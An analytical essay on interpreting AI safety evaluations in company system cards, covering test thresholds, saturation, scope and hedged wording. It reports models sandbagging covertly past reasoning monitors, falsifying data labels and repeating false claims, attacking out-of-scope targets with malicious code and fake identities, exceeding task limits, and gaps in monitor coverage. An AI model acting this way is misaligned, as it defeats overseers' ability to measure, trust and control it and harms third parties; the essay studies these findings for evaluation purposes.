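Two kinds of test need different thresholds. A *rule-out* test measures something so basic to a dangerous activity that any dangerous model could do it, so failing is evidence that the model lacks the ability, but passing proves little. A *rule-in* test is so close to the dangerous activity that passing is enough to establish the ability, but a model may fail and still be dangerous. OpenAI's browser test was a rule-in test. To support a claim that a model lacks an ability, a company needs rule-out tests, because failure on a very hard rule-in test shows much less than it may appear to.

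Because models improve and elicitation is imperfect, a warning has to come before the danger. Google DeepMind uses "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold", which flags that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. In general, a safe place for such a threshold is

alert threshold = dangerous score − what better elicitation could add − growth before the next test

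If a score of 70 would be dangerous, better elicitation could add 15 points, and the next model might add another 10, then the warning threshold should be 45. Companies seldom publish all of these numbers, so outsiders usually can't check whether the margin is wide enough.

The timing of the threshold also matters, because a company that has already seen the scores can set the threshold just above them. OpenAI introduced three of its four Critical-level biology tests in the Astra card. It says that setting thresholds for them is "difficult" and that it relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. It doesn't say whether it set the thresholds before it saw Astra's results. The table gives Astra's best score on each test, including scores from the helpful-only version.

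| What the model has to predict | Astra | Preliminary threshold |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a harmless virus used in gene therapy assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How well certain bat coronaviruses enter cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Three of the gaps are wide enough that a modest change to the threshold would make no difference. The gap is narrower on the gene therapy test, and Anthropic uses a different threshold for a test on the same subject from the same developer, Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic counts a result as notable if the model beats a simple use of ESM-2, a public protein model. ESM-2 scores 0.288 on OpenAI's version of the test, so Astra's 0.528 would be notable under Anthropic's rule, though it is below OpenAI's threshold. Both companies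 may be right, because the two tests use different data and scoring, and Anthropic doesn't treat a notable result as proof that a model has reached CB-2. Still, readers learn little from a claim that a model scored below a threshold if they don't know how the company chose it.

Sometimes a company doesn't state the threshold. Astra scored 78.05% on a test of 41 bugs from OpenAI's research, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI says this is below its threshold for High ability in AI self-improvement, but it doesn't give the threshold in its description of the test, so it could be 80% or 95%.

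### When the test is saturated

A rule-out test stops working once harmless models pass it too. In the earlier example, the reader began with a 30% chance that the model was dangerous. If 99% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones pass the test, a pass raises that chance only to 32%. The company learns almost nothing from the pass, and it no longer has a low score to support its claim that the model lacks the ability.

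Anthropic ran into this problem with a test of online influence campaigns. Tier 2 of its framework covers models that can run deceptive campaigns from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, build trust with their targets and gradually change people's beliefs without those people noticing. In the test, a model runs a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media, with obstacles such as account bans. The campaign tries to discourage support for a candidate in one scenario and to inflame social divisions in the other. Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels and reports the median score, out of 32, at the hardest level.

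The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 and 28.5, in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2. Anthropic nevertheless calls the result "inconclusive". It says that the test appears saturated and that the simulated users were versions of Claude, so the scores don't show whether the model could win real people's trust or permanently change their beliefs.

These are sound reasons for not announcing either that the model has reached Tier 2 or that it hasn't, so "inconclusive" is accurate. What a company does while it is unsure matters more. Anthropic says that it is improving its protections and building a more realistic test, and that the normal version of the model refuses both tasks. It does not say that it will treat the model as Tier 2 in the meantime, although it does choose the more cautious option when it has a similar doubt about biological weapons.

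The test also gave little warning. In July, Anthropic had described the helpful-only Claude Opus 5 as "well below" the ability needed to run an autonomous operation. Opus 5 scored 23.5 and 26.0 on the same two scenarios, and the second score was only 2.5 points below one in the Tier 2 range. Anthropic doesn't say in its account of the test where that range begins. Mythos 5, released in June, had scored 24.0 and 23.5. An alert threshold would have had to be at least five points below the dangerous level to give notice one release ahead.

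OpenAI had a similar problem with Astra in the same month and resolved it differently. Astra exceeded the High threshold on three biology tests, but two of them may be saturated, and OpenAI is considering retiring those two. It still treated Astra as High. That decision was easier for OpenAI than it would have been for Anthropic, because OpenAI only had to keep its existing High-level safeguards.

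### Relying on judgment instead

As models reach the top scores on automated tests, companies rely more on people's opinions of them. Anthropic no longer runs its older automated tests of AI research because recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of them. It bases its conclusion that Mythos 5.1 can't replace its researchers mainly on their daily experience with the model. It also cites internal measures of research speed, many of which it has removed from the public version of its risk report.

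The CB-2 claim also depends heavily on judgment. Dyno Therapeutics gave Mythos 5.1 a task in designing biological sequences that 57 skilled people had also attempted. The model beat the 75th percentile of human scores on design and the 90th on prediction. Anthropic calls this kind of skill "necessary but insufficient" for designing new sequences. That makes the task a rule-out test, and because the model passed, the result can't be used to rule out the ability.

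Anthropic still says that the model is below CB-2, because experts who worked with it found that it produced few new ideas, accepted weak plans and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch. The biology experts rated how much the model helped on a scale from 0 to 4. Their median score was 2, and no expert gave a 4, which meant help comparable to a world-leading specialist's.

Another exercise provides some evidence against Anthropic's conclusion. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, planned a defence against an imaginary crop disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell the plant specialists' plans from the generalists', and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. That suggests Mythos 5.1 can replace a good deal of ordinary expertise. CB-2 concerns much rarer expertise, so Anthropic's conclusion is still plausible. But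 it rests on a few people's opinions, and outsiders can't repeat the exercise as they could an automated test.

### Danger below the threshold

A model can be correctly judged below a threshold and still be dangerous. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also said that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model that speeds up such a team without replacing its rarest expert is still below the threshold.

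Thresholds save a company from having to argue about every small improvement, but it is a mistake to read them as the point where danger begins. Anthropic avoids this mistake when it describes the remaining risk from known chemical and biological weapons, with safeguards in place, as low "but still not negligible".

### Sandbagging

The argument so far holds only if the model is trying to do well on the test. *Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on a test, and OpenAI checked whether it could detect this in Astra. It told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the models to hide what they were doing, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of the questions that Sol had deliberately failed, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra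 tried to sandbag covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

In its report on the launch, *Transformer*, a news site about AI, quoted this admission without the word "reliably", which makes it sound as if OpenAI would catch nothing.

The admission still weakens the premise that the model performed as well as it can. A company's report that it had seen no sign of sandbagging would have been some evidence with Sol, but it is weak evidence with Astra. In the example with skilled testers, if half of the models with the dangerous ability would fail the test on purpose, the share of models with the ability that score below the threshold rises from 10% to 55%. The chance that a low-scoring model has the ability rises from 5% to 21%.

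Sandbagging can only lower a score. The possibility of it is therefore a reason to doubt OpenAI's claims that Astra is below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement, but not its conclusion that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity. Astra fixed 78% of the research bugs. A model that could fix 94% of them would also score 78% if its score dropped as much as in OpenAI's experiment.

OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, so the experiment measures whether the model can do it, not whether it tends to do it of its own accord. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly and mentioned that its reasoning was monitored, but didn't ask it to hide anything, the monitor caught the sandbagging about as often as when Astra didn't know it was monitored. The UK AI Security Institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without being asked.

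An article in Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying he is "very worried" that Astra is sandbagging on safety-related tasks it doesn't like. Williams is well placed to notice this, but the article gives no evidence for his suspicion.

When a stronger model scores lower than its predecessor, testers should find out why before they use the score as evidence of inability, because it may understate what the model can do. On a protein-binding test that OpenAI has since retired, Sol scored 7.6% and the more capable Astra scored zero. OpenAI doesn't explain the drop, which may have an innocent cause. Separately, it found that a variable name in the test had revealed part of the answer to some earlier versions of the model.

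Anthropic had another model rate 800 records of Mythos 5.1 taking dangerous-ability tests for signs of sandbagging, and none scored above 1 out of 10. By the 3 / *n* rule, obvious sandbagging probably occurs in fewer than 0.4% of such runs. Anthropic calls the audit "lightweight", and it could only find sandbagging visible in the record. The 500 biology records also came from tests of whether the model can help with known weapons, an ability Anthropic already assumes it has. The audit therefore gives little support to the CB-2 claim.

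Everyday use may be a better check. Anthropic's researchers relied on Mythos 5.1 extensively before its release, and to hide its research ability from them, the model would have had to do worse work day after day. That seems harder than failing a short test, although a model could still hold back on a few kinds of task. Further training on a tested task might also bring out hidden ability, and OpenAI lists such training among the methods that could produce higher scores.

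### Assuming the ability as a precaution

A company that can't show that its model lacks a dangerous ability can act as if the model has it. Anthropic did this with Opus 4 in 2025, and it is now common practice when the ability is helping people make known biological weapons. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons, and applies the matching safeguards anyway. OpenAI rated Astra High in biology as the same kind of precaution.

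Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safety and security measures before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026, the company added "tracked capability levels" for some kinds of risk to its framework. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls these levels an improvement but notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with limited outside accountability.

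The main benefit of adding safeguards as a precaution is that the company no longer has to prove the model lacks the dangerous ability. If the model turns out to have it, the safeguards are already in place. If there is a 5% chance that the model has the ability, effective safeguards are worth having when the harm they would prevent is more than 20 times their cost.

Much of the burden falls on legitimate users. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for hacking in Fable 5.1 and says its filters will still block some harmless or borderline requests. The filters raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to be triggered than Opus 5's. In biology, Anthropic restricts research that could be used for good or harm, and scientists who need it must go through a vetting programme.

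The public may also learn less about what a model can do. Anthropic says that once the protections for a threshold are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed that threshold. Readers then have to judge the safeguards instead.

When a company assumes as a precaution that a model has reached one capability level, it also shifts the argument about inability to the next level. Anthropic assumes that Mythos 5.1 can help with known weapons but says it has not reached CB-2, and OpenAI assumes that Astra has reached High but says it has not reached Critical. The tests for these higher levels are newer, and OpenAI's thresholds for them are still preliminary. Anthropic has given Mythos 5.1 broader biology safeguards than Opus 5, so less depends on whether the company is right about CB-2.

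## The scope: which model, in which setting, at which time

Workado, an Arizona company, sold an online tool for detecting AI-written text. It advertised the tool as 98.3% accurate on the output of ChatGPT, Claude, Bard and GPT-4. The number came from a real test, but on a different kind of text than most customers wanted to check.

The details come from *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency. According to the FTC, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% figure was its accuracy on academic text. Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing but never tested it on such text. The students had done so and made their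 results public. The model's best accuracy was 74.5% on a mix of human-written and AI-written non-academic text. It caught only 53.2% of the AI-written non-academic texts.

In August 2025 the FTC approved a final order that bars Workado from advertising how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence. Workado must also post a description of that evidence within a day of making such a claim on its website, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025). An honest description of the evidence for the 98.3% figure would have included the word "academic", which would have let customers see the problem.

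When it announced the case, the FTC made a smaller mistake of the same kind. It called 53% the detector's "accuracy rate on general-purpose content", although 53.2% is only the share of AI-written texts that the detector caught. If both of the students' figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, then

(53.2% + share of human texts correctly passed) / 2 = 74.5%

and the detector correctly passed about 96% of the human texts. A coin toss would pass half of them. The FTC's comparison with a coin toss is therefore fair for someone who wants to catch AI-written marketing copy, but not for a writer who fears a false accusation.

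### Five questions

A reader can establish the scope of a result by asking which version the testers used, with which safeguards, in which setting and language, for which users, and when. Workado's claim failed because of the setting. The table uses results from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card to show how much each answer can matter.

| Question | Result under one condition | Result under another |
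|---|---|---|
| Which version? | Astra never followed harmful instructions on a planted message board | GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, did so in 11% of runs |
| Which safeguards? | GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of tests without the confirmation policy | 7.4% with it |
| Which setting? | OpenAI's dots agents overstepped a task's limits in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last | 19.7% with ten |
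| Which users? | Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits under standard access | 92% for vetted security professionals |
| What date? | Astra tried to get round warnings in 19% of runs in the test OpenAI published at launch | 17.4% in results from late September |

Even an accurate figure from the table can mislead in a headline that omits the condition. "GPT-6 ignores malicious instructions from other agents" would be true of Astra in this test and false of GPT-6 Sol. The language of the prompts is also easy to overlook, because companies seldom mention it in a headline. A refusal rate measured on English prompts doesn't establish the rate in Tagalog, and Khuu and colleagues found only one piece of evidence on multilingual support in the GPT-5 card.

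OpenAI designed its dots agents to keep working indefinitely, but tested them on runs of seven or twelve tasks, each with a first task, five or ten related tasks, and a last task. It measured a violation rate of 8.6% over seven tasks and 19.7% over twelve. If every task carried the same independent risk, the first rate would imply about 14% over twelve tasks, so the risk per task may grow as a run gets longer. The violations were moderate, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, and OpenAI got better results on the longer runs when it also set an explicit reasoning budget. Still, a customer who leaves an agent running for months will give it far more than twelve tasks.

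### The model and the system around it

OpenAI tested Astra in several configurations. Tests without safeguards usually overstate how often the finished product fails, but results from tests with safeguards apply only to the products and accounts that have them.

OpenAI ran its deception tests without the standard instructions that it adds in its own products to discourage deception. In one test, the model gets a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. OpenAI counts how often the model's final message doesn't disclose this. At maximum reasoning effort, the rate was 77.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.6% for Astra. ChatGPT users should see lower rates because the model gets the extra instructions there. Outside developers who build on Astra write their own instructions, so the test may be closer to what their customers experience.

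OpenAI ran its teen safety tests with its under-18 protections switched on. Those protections apply to users whom OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18, so the scores don't cover a 15-year-old whom the system classifies as an adult.

SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, tested Astra with OpenAI's filters off to find out what the model can do in biology, and tested a version with the safeguards to find out how well they work. The version with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. Readers can't infer from the ability scores how much help an ordinary user would get, or from the refusal rate how dangerous the model would be if somebody removed the safeguards.

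Protection can also depend on how a customer connects to the model. In the safety overview of Astra's card, OpenAI says it has added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to "all tool-using inference" in the model's external deployment. Later in the card, it explains that coverage varies. In many cases the monitor can pause or end a conversation. For one type of request from outside developers, it can only send an alert, because those requests carry no identifier linking them into a single conversation. OpenAI doesn't run the monitor on the Chat Completions interface, where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time. The monitor also runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes.

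The difference between groups of users is especially large in hacking. Astra completes 92% of proof-of-concept requests from members of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for vetted security professionals, because they need to show that a flaw is exploitable before they can decide how urgently to fix it. Even for them, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced hacking. OpenAI gives accounts that it considers risky a stricter version that refuses more. The claim that Astra rarely writes exploits is true for ordinary accounts, but it doesn't cover a thief who takes over a trusted one. OpenAI includes that possibility in its threat model and requires individual members of the programme to turn on extra account security.

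### From the test to real use

Even when a test uses the right model and the right safeguards, the model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Astra's evaluation awareness therefore affects how to read the two most informative outside tests of its behaviour.

Apollo Research had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days and could read the model's reasoning for two of them. It used six simulated environments designed to elicit deception or sabotage. In one, the research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. Chance can't explain the gap, since the 95% intervals are roughly 0.1% to 0.3% for Astra and 27% to 46% for Sol. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction.

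Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples at maximum reasoning effort, compared with the 41.1% Apollo measured at another setting. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

A rough calculation shows how much the awareness could matter. Suppose Astra never falsifies labels when it mentions being tested, so that all 17 cases come from the other runs. Taking the higher awareness rate,

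rate when unaware = 0.17% / (1 − 0.506) = 0.34%

That is still about a hundredth of Sol's rate. To reach 36%, Astra would have to recognise the test in about 99.5% of runs. The awareness rate in this task may differ from the overall figure, and Astra may recognise tests without mentioning it, but the awareness Apollo could see is far too low to account for the improvement. Apollo's caution about alignment in general is sensible, because nobody could settle that question with six environments in three days. But Astra is probably better than Sol on this one behaviour, at least in situations that resemble the test.

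The UK AI Security Institute's hacking test has the opposite problem, because awareness there may make Astra look worse than it is. The institute based the test on recent cases in which AI models attacked real open-source projects. Other language models simulated every tool, and earlier attempts at each challenge had supposedly failed. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. Its attacks included contributing malicious code to a simulated open-source project and inventing identities to deceive the developers. In some runs it first made legitimate contributions to win their trust.

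The rate was 2 in 500 runs when the institute said more explicitly that the internet was off limits, and about 30 times higher when Astra had to work that out for itself. In a subset of runs that were more likely to produce violations, Astra always considered in its reasoning what was in scope, and often went ahead anyway. It often asked the user for permission (81%), but sometimes (27%) proceeded after only automated replies. A company that uses Astra for security work should write its limits down, because a claim about explicit limits may not hold for unwritten ones.

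Astra sometimes had good reason to suspect that the environment was simulated, because it correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that nothing is real, the 12% rate is much weaker evidence about real networks. But the institute points out that models from other companies have wrongly described part of their environment as simulated before taking real out-of-scope actions. Such a belief is not much of a safeguard if it can be wrong. The institute is running further experiments to find out how much the belief matters for Astra.

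OpenAI says testers can treat a test in which the model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored much like one the model saw during training. One remedy is to make the test more like real work, as OpenAI did by replaying its staff's coding tasks. Astra's reasoning still showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of those replays, compared with 0.76% of the original traffic. The original traffic came from a mix of models, so the replay doesn't account for the whole difference. OpenAI also found that reasoning about grading or monitoring was almost equally common in the replays and in production, which is better evidence that the replays are realistic.

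### Results that change after publication

Some of the changes OpenAI made to the Astra card in September affect what a reader can conclude. On September 9 the company clarified which alignment tests it had built after training Astra, so readers know the model can't have been trained on those tests. On the same day it removed a chart comparing metrics, "to reduce confusion", so anyone who had cited the chart can no longer point to it. Since September 22 the card has shown only the corrected health scores, so readers can't see how large the error was.

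OpenAI deserves credit for keeping a dated change log instead of editing silently, but the models change too. OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it originally released, so "GPT-5.6 Sol" in the Astra card may not be quite the model described in Sol's own card. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an October update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and an addendum for another Luna update on October 29. A September result for Luna may therefore not describe the model that customers have used since, even though the name is the same.

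### Variants without a card of their own

When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, the system card covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. The lack of separate safety results for one of the world's strongest models was less alarming than it looked. OpenAI describes the Pro version in its GPT-5 card as the ordinary reasoning model with a setting for "parallel test time compute", which roughly means that the system works on several attempts at once. OpenAI (2026) says in its GPT-5.5 card that it generally treats the ordinary model's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro, and tests Pro separately when it thinks the setting could change the risk.

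A good argument for this policy is that anyone can run the ordinary model many times and keep the best answer, so it should already be safe under that kind of use. The argument is stronger for behaviour, such as whether a model refuses a request, than for ability. The outside lab Irregular gave Astra ten long hacking scenarios. Astra's average success rate was 59%, but it solved nine of the ten at least once. A version that could reliably identify its own successful attempts would score closer to 90%.

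OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra Pro to subscribers on its Pro, Business and Enterprise plans at launch, according to 9to5Mac, a technology news site. The Astra card has no separate results for Astra Pro. The omission hardly matters for cybersecurity, where OpenAI already treats Astra as Critical. It matters more for biology, because OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is below Critical there rests partly on a fairly narrow gap on the gene therapy test. OpenAI could settle whether Astra Pro is also below Critical by publishing its score on that test.

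### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

With Fable 5, the version a customer got could depend on what the customer asked. Anthropic wanted to stop competitors from using the model to develop their own large language models. In its June 2026 system card, it said it would reduce Fable 5's effectiveness on such requests without telling the user. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the passage, which lists methods such as altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. But for requests about hacking and biology, Fable 5 visibly handed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

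Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The 0.03% is an average over all customers, most of whom never ask for this kind of help. The limit would apply to about 30% of the affected organisations' requests if they sent an average amount of traffic, or about 0.3% if they sent 100 times the average. Either way, they could not tell which answers the limit had weakened. An outside researcher who tested Fable 5's skill at AI development might have mistaken the limit's effect for a weakness in the model.

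Fortune (2026) reported that critics felt a tool should either do what the user asks or admit that it won't. Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours, apologised, and said that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8. It explained that attackers can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so it has to be broader than a hidden one and will block more harmless requests. Mowshowitz accepts that this was the real reason but still thinks the decision was a serious mistake. He argues that a visible limit that applied ten times as often would do less damage, because a hidden one makes many unaffected users suspect that the model is sabotaging their work. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

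Anthropic did disclose the limit, which is how its critics found out about it. But the disclosure was in a 319-page document, and customers who read only the launch claims would not have known that the published results might not apply to them.

### Limits that inform and limits that empty a claim

Every result has limits, and a company that states them shouldn't look worse than one that doesn't. A stated limit is useful if it helps the reader work out where the result applies and in which direction it is likely to be wrong. In its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs will not violate its harassment policy, which means about one in 2,100 will. OpenAI says that the estimate is based on conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking and leaves out all other safeguards. The finished product should therefore do better, and the estimate will be off if people use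 the new model differently from the old one.

A single word can limit the scope of a claim. The Filipino version of OpenAI's launch post calls Astra "our" most aligned model, while the Chinese version calls it the most aligned in the world. OpenAI's tests compare Astra mainly with OpenAI's own earlier models, so they can support the Filipino wording. The Filipino post also mentions that Sol ran without production safeguards in the planted-target test, so its failure rate there is not an estimate of its failure rate in ordinary use.

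A limit makes a claim useless when it excludes the use the company is making the claim about. If Workado had advertised "98.3% accurate on research abstracts", the statement would have been true, but a marketing firm would have had no reason to buy the tool. Readers can check any headline claim by adding its limit back and asking whether the claim still supports their decision. "Resisted every attack under test conditions" fails this check if the company doesn't describe the conditions, because no later attack could prove it wrong.

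The limits of separate tests can together leave a question unanswered. OpenAI gives informative warnings about its main conversation tests and its factual accuracy test, and a similar one about its mental health tests. Given these limits, a parent or an employer can't use any of these tests to find out how often Astra will give a harmful reply in an ordinary conversation. An estimate like the one for GPT-5.4 would answer that question much better, but OpenAI's account of its conversation tests for Astra doesn't include one.

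## Hedges: what qualifying words do to a claim

In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it has "not seen evidence" that the model conceals reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, "indicating that the evasion risk may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks." The idea is that a model that can't hide its reasoning can evade a monitor only on tasks that take little reasoning. This may well be right, but "not seen evidence", "indicating", "may" and "largely" each weaken the claim, and together they commit OpenAI to very little.

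Linguists call qualifying words *hedges*. George Lakoff introduced the term in 1972 for words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy", such as "sort of" and "strictly speaking". Ken Hyland, who studied research articles in the 1990s, used a definition that suits safety claims better. For him, a hedge shows that writers are not fully committed to the truth of a statement, or don't want to state it categorically. Scientific papers are full of hedges, and Hyland saw them as a normal part of stating a result accurately.

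### The weakest-truth test

A reader can judge how much a hedged sentence asserts by writing down the weakest situation in which it would still be true, then comparing that with the impression the sentence gives. The table describes that weakest situation for six kinds of hedge. The probability example comes from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) and concerns models whose own misaligned actions might contribute to a later catastrophe. The commitment example comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which the company posted after its models broke into real computer systems during tests.

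| What the hedge limits | Source | Wording | Weakest state of affairs in which it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Bowman and colleagues | "very low, but not fully negligible, risk" | The risk is as high as anything the writers would call very low |
| Evidence | OpenAI | "have not seen evidence of" hidden reasoning | Astra hides its reasoning, and OpenAI missed it |
| Amount | Google DeepMind | Red-teaming "significantly" raised Gemini 2.5's protection rate | The rate rose by an amount the company thought worth mentioning |
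| Commitment | Anthropic | "planning to work with METR for an independent review" | Anthropic had the plan that day and dropped it later |
| Source | OpenAI | It believes Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | OpenAI sincerely believes this and is wrong |
| Design | Anthropic | Safeguards "to prevent misuse for cybersecurity and biology" | Anthropic built them for that purpose, and they often fail |

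These are the worst cases the wording allows, and the truth is usually better. Readers also have good reason to assume more than the literal minimum. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people expect a speaker to give as much information as the conversation needs. Someone who hears that OpenAI hasn't seen evidence of hidden reasoning will therefore assume that OpenAI looked hard for it. The test shows how much of the conclusion depends on such assumptions, so readers can check them.

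The figures behind a vague qualifier often appear elsewhere in the document. OpenAI's overview calls Astra "significantly more robust to prompt injections", and the system card gives Gray Swan's success rates for Astra and Sol, so readers can see how large the difference is. "Up to" needs more care, because "up to 90% fewer harmful answers" is true even if one category of question improved by 90% and the others hardly changed. A reader also needs the average.

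A hedge can also understate what a company has done. Anthropic wrote on August 31 that it was "planning" a review with METR, but it had already begun assembling transcripts for METR that month.

Hedges often weaken the commitments in safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. A company that says it "may consider" a pause keeps its word even if it never considers one. All twelve also scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, partly because they used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

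Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that keeping some discretion may be practical when the technology is so uncertain. California's SB-53 may also encourage vague wording that makes frameworks hard to enforce. Under the law, a large AI developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one.

### "No evidence of"

The statement "we found no evidence of X" counts against X only as far as the search would have found X if it were there. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some hidden fault. The company's search catches the fault with probability *s* if it exists, and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the model has the fault is

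0.5 × (1 − *s*) / (0.5 × (1 − *s*) + 0.5) = (1 − *s*) / (2 − *s*)

If a search that catches the fault 90% of the time finds nothing, the chance that the fault exists drops from 50% to 9%. If the search catches it only 10% of the time, the chance drops to 47%, so the reader has learned almost nothing. The company could publish the same sentence in both cases.

Several weak searches can add up to a strong one if they fail for different reasons. Ten independent searches that each catch a fault 10% of the time would all miss it 35% of the time. If the chance of a fault was 50% to begin with, finding nothing in all ten lowers it to 26%. If all ten have the same blind spot, finding nothing lowers it only to 47%.

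Anthropic's search for security incidents in its own tests shows how a blind spot can arise. In July 2026 the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during a hacking test, and found three cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed another set of transcripts with internet access. Anthropic came across that set in August and found a fourth incident in it, from January, which the July scan could not have caught despite its size.

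Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity", a qualifier that does not rule out milder ones.

The search found all four known incidents, so its catch rate is probably above about half, at least for incidents like these. A search with catch rate *s* finds four out of four with probability *s*⁴, which is below 5% if *s* is less than 0.47. But Anthropic already knew about these incidents, and all four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so a different kind of incident might be harder to spot. A stronger check would be to plant invented incidents of many kinds among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

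OpenAI's statement about hidden reasoning has a similar gap. The overview gives no catch rate, and reasoning disguised as ordinary text is hard to notice. OpenAI could estimate a rate by training a model to disguise its reasoning this way and measuring how often OpenAI's methods detect it. Without such a figure, the absence of evidence is only a weak reason to believe that Astra can't disguise its reasoning.

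### How people read "unlikely"

In 1951 the CIA's office for national estimates wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by its Soviet-bloc neighbours should be considered a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant a chance of about 65%, but a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean a much lower one. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what probability they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He told the story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), where he proposed giving such phrases fixed numerical ranges.

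In a later experiment, 23 NATO officers, all used to reading intelligence reports, assigned percentages to phrases such as "highly unlikely" and "probably". They largely agreed about "better than even", which comes close to stating a number, but differed widely on most of the others.

Readers often misinterpret qualifying words even when the words have published definitions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues gave 223 volunteers sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probabilities they conveyed. The answers were typically closer to 50% than the panel intended. In 2014 the researchers found the same pattern among more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. Readers' answers were closer to the intended probabilities when the sentence included the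 numerical range next to the words.

A company that calls a catastrophe "very unlikely" may alarm some readers more than it means to and reassure others too much, because the phrase could describe a chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. For a harm that might kill many people, that thousandfold difference matters more than almost anything else in the document.

Graded words also make mistakes easy to overlook. The executive summary of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 card originally called the alignment risk "low", while the detailed section called it "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary 16 days after publication. (In the card for Fable 5.1, the company deliberately changed its assessment from "very low" to "low".) If the summary had said 1% and the detailed section 0.1%, somebody would probably have noticed the mismatch before publication.

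Such words are also hard to combine. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, one claim is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims are weaker: two call it "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely", each on different grounds. Suppose a reader starts from 50%, and that each "unlikely" ground alone would lower this to 30% and each "somewhat unlikely" one to 40%. If the four grounds are independent, the reader can multiply the odds:

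(30/70)² × (40/60)² = 0.082

This gives a probability of about 7.5%, so "very unlikely" would be a fair summary. But if all four depend on the same assumption, for example that a misaligned model would show signs of misalignment somewhere, the probability could stay near 30%.

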